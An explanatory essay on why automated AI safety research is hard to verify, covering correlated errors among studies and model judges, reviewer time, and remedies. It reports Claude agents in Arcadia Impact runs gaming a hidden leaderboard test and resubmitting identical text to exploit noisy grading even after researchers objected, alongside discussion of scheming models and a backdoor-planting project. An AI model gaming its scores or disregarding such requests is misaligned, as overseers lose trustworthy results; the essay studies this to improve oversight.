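*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe and assess it, while people gradually hand over more of the work. The paper argues that this plan could end with researchers confidently releasing a dangerous model, even if no agent is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

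Individual studies could contain errors that nobody notices. Training agents by rewarding work that looks right teaches them to avoid the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the filename could reveal the test to the model taking it. If agents later design their own safety metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that optimises it.

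Sound studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and that each paper's result is always reassuring if the model is honest but only half the time if it is scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, ten reassuring results lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

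Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten results would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming after the same ten papers is then about 9%. A thousand more papers based on the theory would leave it at 9%, but research that halved the doubt about the theory would lower it to about 5%. A reviewer's time is therefore much better spent on the theory than on an eleventh paper.

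In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

### The hopeful view and the replies to it

Carlsmith agrees that evaluation could fail, but thinks progress on research that is easier to evaluate can help with the harder kind. If agents could do empirical safety research as well as the best experts, a lab could use them to run a huge number of experiments on how to review research. For example, it could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. It could also have one model argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and count how often an uninformed judge picks the true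 one.

A lab can also evaluate the process that produces the research. Suppose people can check a model's work on problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three. They can train the model on level one and test whether it still does good work at level two. The result is some evidence about how it will do at level three, though Carlsmith warns that a scheming model could manipulate this evidence.

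Bowkis and colleagues reply that there is no direct way to measure whether good performance carries over to a task nobody can evaluate. For instance, training an agent to predict the results of honesty tests helps only to the extent that those tests measure honesty. Still, they recommend some of the same experiments, including tests on research that people finished after a model's training cutoff. The two sides disagree more about how much confidence a good result would justify than about which experiments to try.

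In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) gives a different reason for hope, which is that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that does safety research as well as they do and that they can trust more than themselves. People can still understand research at that level. If the model has poor research taste, it can try many things, and people can filter the findings and ask for many replications of the most interesting ones. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria.

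Replication removes luck but not a mistake that every copy of the agent makes, and repeated tests on a poor proxy have the same limitation. Even if people can understand the research, there may be too much of it for them to read.

Reviewers may also be underconfident. If they know that some of the work is wrong, but not which parts, they may give all of it little weight. A lab that gives a thousand machine-written studies only as much weight as ten human ones avoids a false sense of safety, but it gets very little for its money.

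### What correlated errors do to volume

Suppose n reports estimate the same quantity with equally large errors, and the errors of any two reports have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n times the variance of one report. Independent reports would give the same precision if their number were

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 20 reports with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9.

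| Reports | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |

No matter how many reports the agents write, the effective number of independent reports can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between reports. Starting from 20 reports with a correlation of 0.5, writing 80 more adds less than a tenth of an independent report, while lowering the correlation to 0.2 adds more than two.

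*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

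Using models from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. Among the leading models in this study, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

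The larger panel doesn't always give better answers. On general questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 92% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was ahead by 71% to 68%. The judges compared short answers, so these figures don't measure how strongly errors in whole research reports are correlated.

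Checking for contradictions won't solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an internally consistent mistake, there is no contradiction to find.

### Reviewers' hours as the costly test

One of Chen and colleagues' searches produced about 150 methods. Reading them all at 30 minutes each would take 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks. At $150 an hour, that would cost $75 per method and $11,250 in total, more than six times the cost of generating and testing them. Chen and colleagues could use benchmarks to rank the methods without reading them, but a team comparing arguments has no such ranking and must rely mainly on human review.

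Suppose the reviewer has ten hours, enough to read 20 of the 150 methods. Another method then helps only if it displaces a worse one from those 20. If the reviewer chooses at random, more methods don't help. If a judge model chooses the 20, the 151st method has a 13% chance of being among them, and if chosen, it adds only the difference between its quality and that of the method it replaces.

The earlier budget formulas show how this affects the best method the reviewer finds, assuming that quality is normally distributed and that reading a method reveals its quality exactly.

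| Judge's correlation with quality | 150 methods, 20 read | 300 methods, 20 read | 150 methods, 40 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 2.46 |

Reading 40 methods takes 20 hours at 30 minutes each, or ten hours at 15 minutes each. Spending an extra $2 of inference per method on clearer write-ups would cost $80, while generating another 150 methods would cost about $960. If the clearer write-ups do halve the reading time, they are a much better purchase. Even experts agree little about safety proposals, so the judge's correlation may well be nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

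Queues like this already exist in other fields. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, told groups of agents to make progress in a field, such as optimisation theory, and not stop. The agents ran on subscriptions costing $800 a month and produced material for 45 papers within weeks, plus eight proposals for laboratory research. In one run, they wrote more notes in the first day than the two researchers could read in a week. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months.

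Making research easier to produce can reduce how much people reliably know. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal whose editor can't see the quality of submissions directly. When ambitious work is hard to produce, its scope is a clue to its quality, because weaker researchers can't easily imitate it. As production gets easier, scope becomes a less useful clue, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. They then volunteer less time because they expect it to achieve less.

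Achim's result is theoretical, and a lab that controls its own agents can tell them to submit less. But the lab's reviewers also lose apparent effort as a clue to quality when any agent can make a weak idea look like months of careful work. Achim finds that better preliminary screening and faster verification both help.

### Three runs that were hard to read

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined three of its own automated research projects. In each, four to six Claude agents submitted findings to a leaderboard that scored each finding on a hidden test. A run usually lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Reading 200 submissions at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours.

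The researchers therefore used "check-ins". They copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what it was trying to do. A judge model then scored how closely the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

In one project, the agents had to teach a model artificial concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started optimising directly for the hidden test. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row.

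In another project, agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built harder tests and found a method that worked, making this the most successful of the three projects. A repeat run had similar results. But the agents' reports became increasingly hard to understand, with titles that included phrases such as "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The researchers still had to verify the work, however sensible it seemed.

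The last project had no clear measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for the claim that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions, and write a blog post about it for a model to grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of getting a high one by chance. They continued even after the researchers asked them to do good science.

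A repeat of the blog-post project also went badly, and the researcher dismissed it, but this time the check-ins revealed some useful work the researcher had missed. One agent, restarted with a fresh memory, began collecting data from a research forum, then went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

Three projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and an agent could lie at a check-in. The instruction to argue for one side may also have encouraged the bad behaviour in the blog-post project. But the researchers' overall impressions were too favourable about the concepts run and too harsh about the repeated blog-post run. Check-ins are an easy way to decide which parts of a long log a person should read.

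### Making each hour of review go further

Clearer outputs are the easiest remedy to adopt. Chen and colleagues froze the short paper on each method before training, so the agents couldn't invent a justification after seeing the results. A monitor also rejected any method whose code differed materially from its paper or whose paper left out an essential detail. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) suggests giving reviewers a compact map of what each conclusion depends on and which checks are still missing. For the ten papers on scheming, such a map would show reviewers the theory they share.

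Reviewers can also ask for fewer outputs. Having an agent pick the most important papers saves time, but people then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent instead produce a few new studies that capture the findings of the whole collection of papers. A second agent tries to predict the collection's conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy shows how much they leave out. This shortens review, but studies that faithfully condense mistaken research will also score well.

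Breaking a question into parts works best when the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a real one. They also note that existing methods for recombining the parts don't properly account for correlated errors.

The size of that second problem depends on how the argument is structured. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true and each has a 95% chance, the conclusion has a 77% chance when the errors are independent, and between 75% and 95% however the errors are correlated. In the scheming example, where each paper was meant to back up the others, one shared doubt raised the risk about ninetyfold. Agents should therefore present a safety case as a chain of necessary steps where they can, and reviewers should be most suspicious of long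 lists of supporting evidence.

Reviewers with different assumptions help catch errors that a clearer report would not fix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human had mentioned. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is therefore useful, but a second and third add less.

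Some evidence also supports keeping people in charge of the review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Human-only teams scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%.

To measure how many errors still get through despite these remedies, a team can test its review process on cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another group, with help from agents, tries to find them. Some of the papers should be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

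Small tests of this kind are imprecise. Kanke's auditors caught eight of ten planted errors, which is consistent with a true rate from 44% to 97%. Narrowing the range to about ten points either way takes some 60 planted errors, or 30 hours of reading at 30 minutes each. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and have found 12 real ones, about three more probably remain. That is likely an underestimate, because the errors agents make naturally may be harder to spot than the ones people think to plant.

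A team could use the same test to compare remedies, for example by giving half its reviewers a map of dependencies and seeing whether they catch more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, it would need about 80 planted errors in each half, or 80 hours of reading in total. Reading every method from one of Chen and colleagues' searches would take only 75 hours, so the comparison makes sense only if several projects share the reading.
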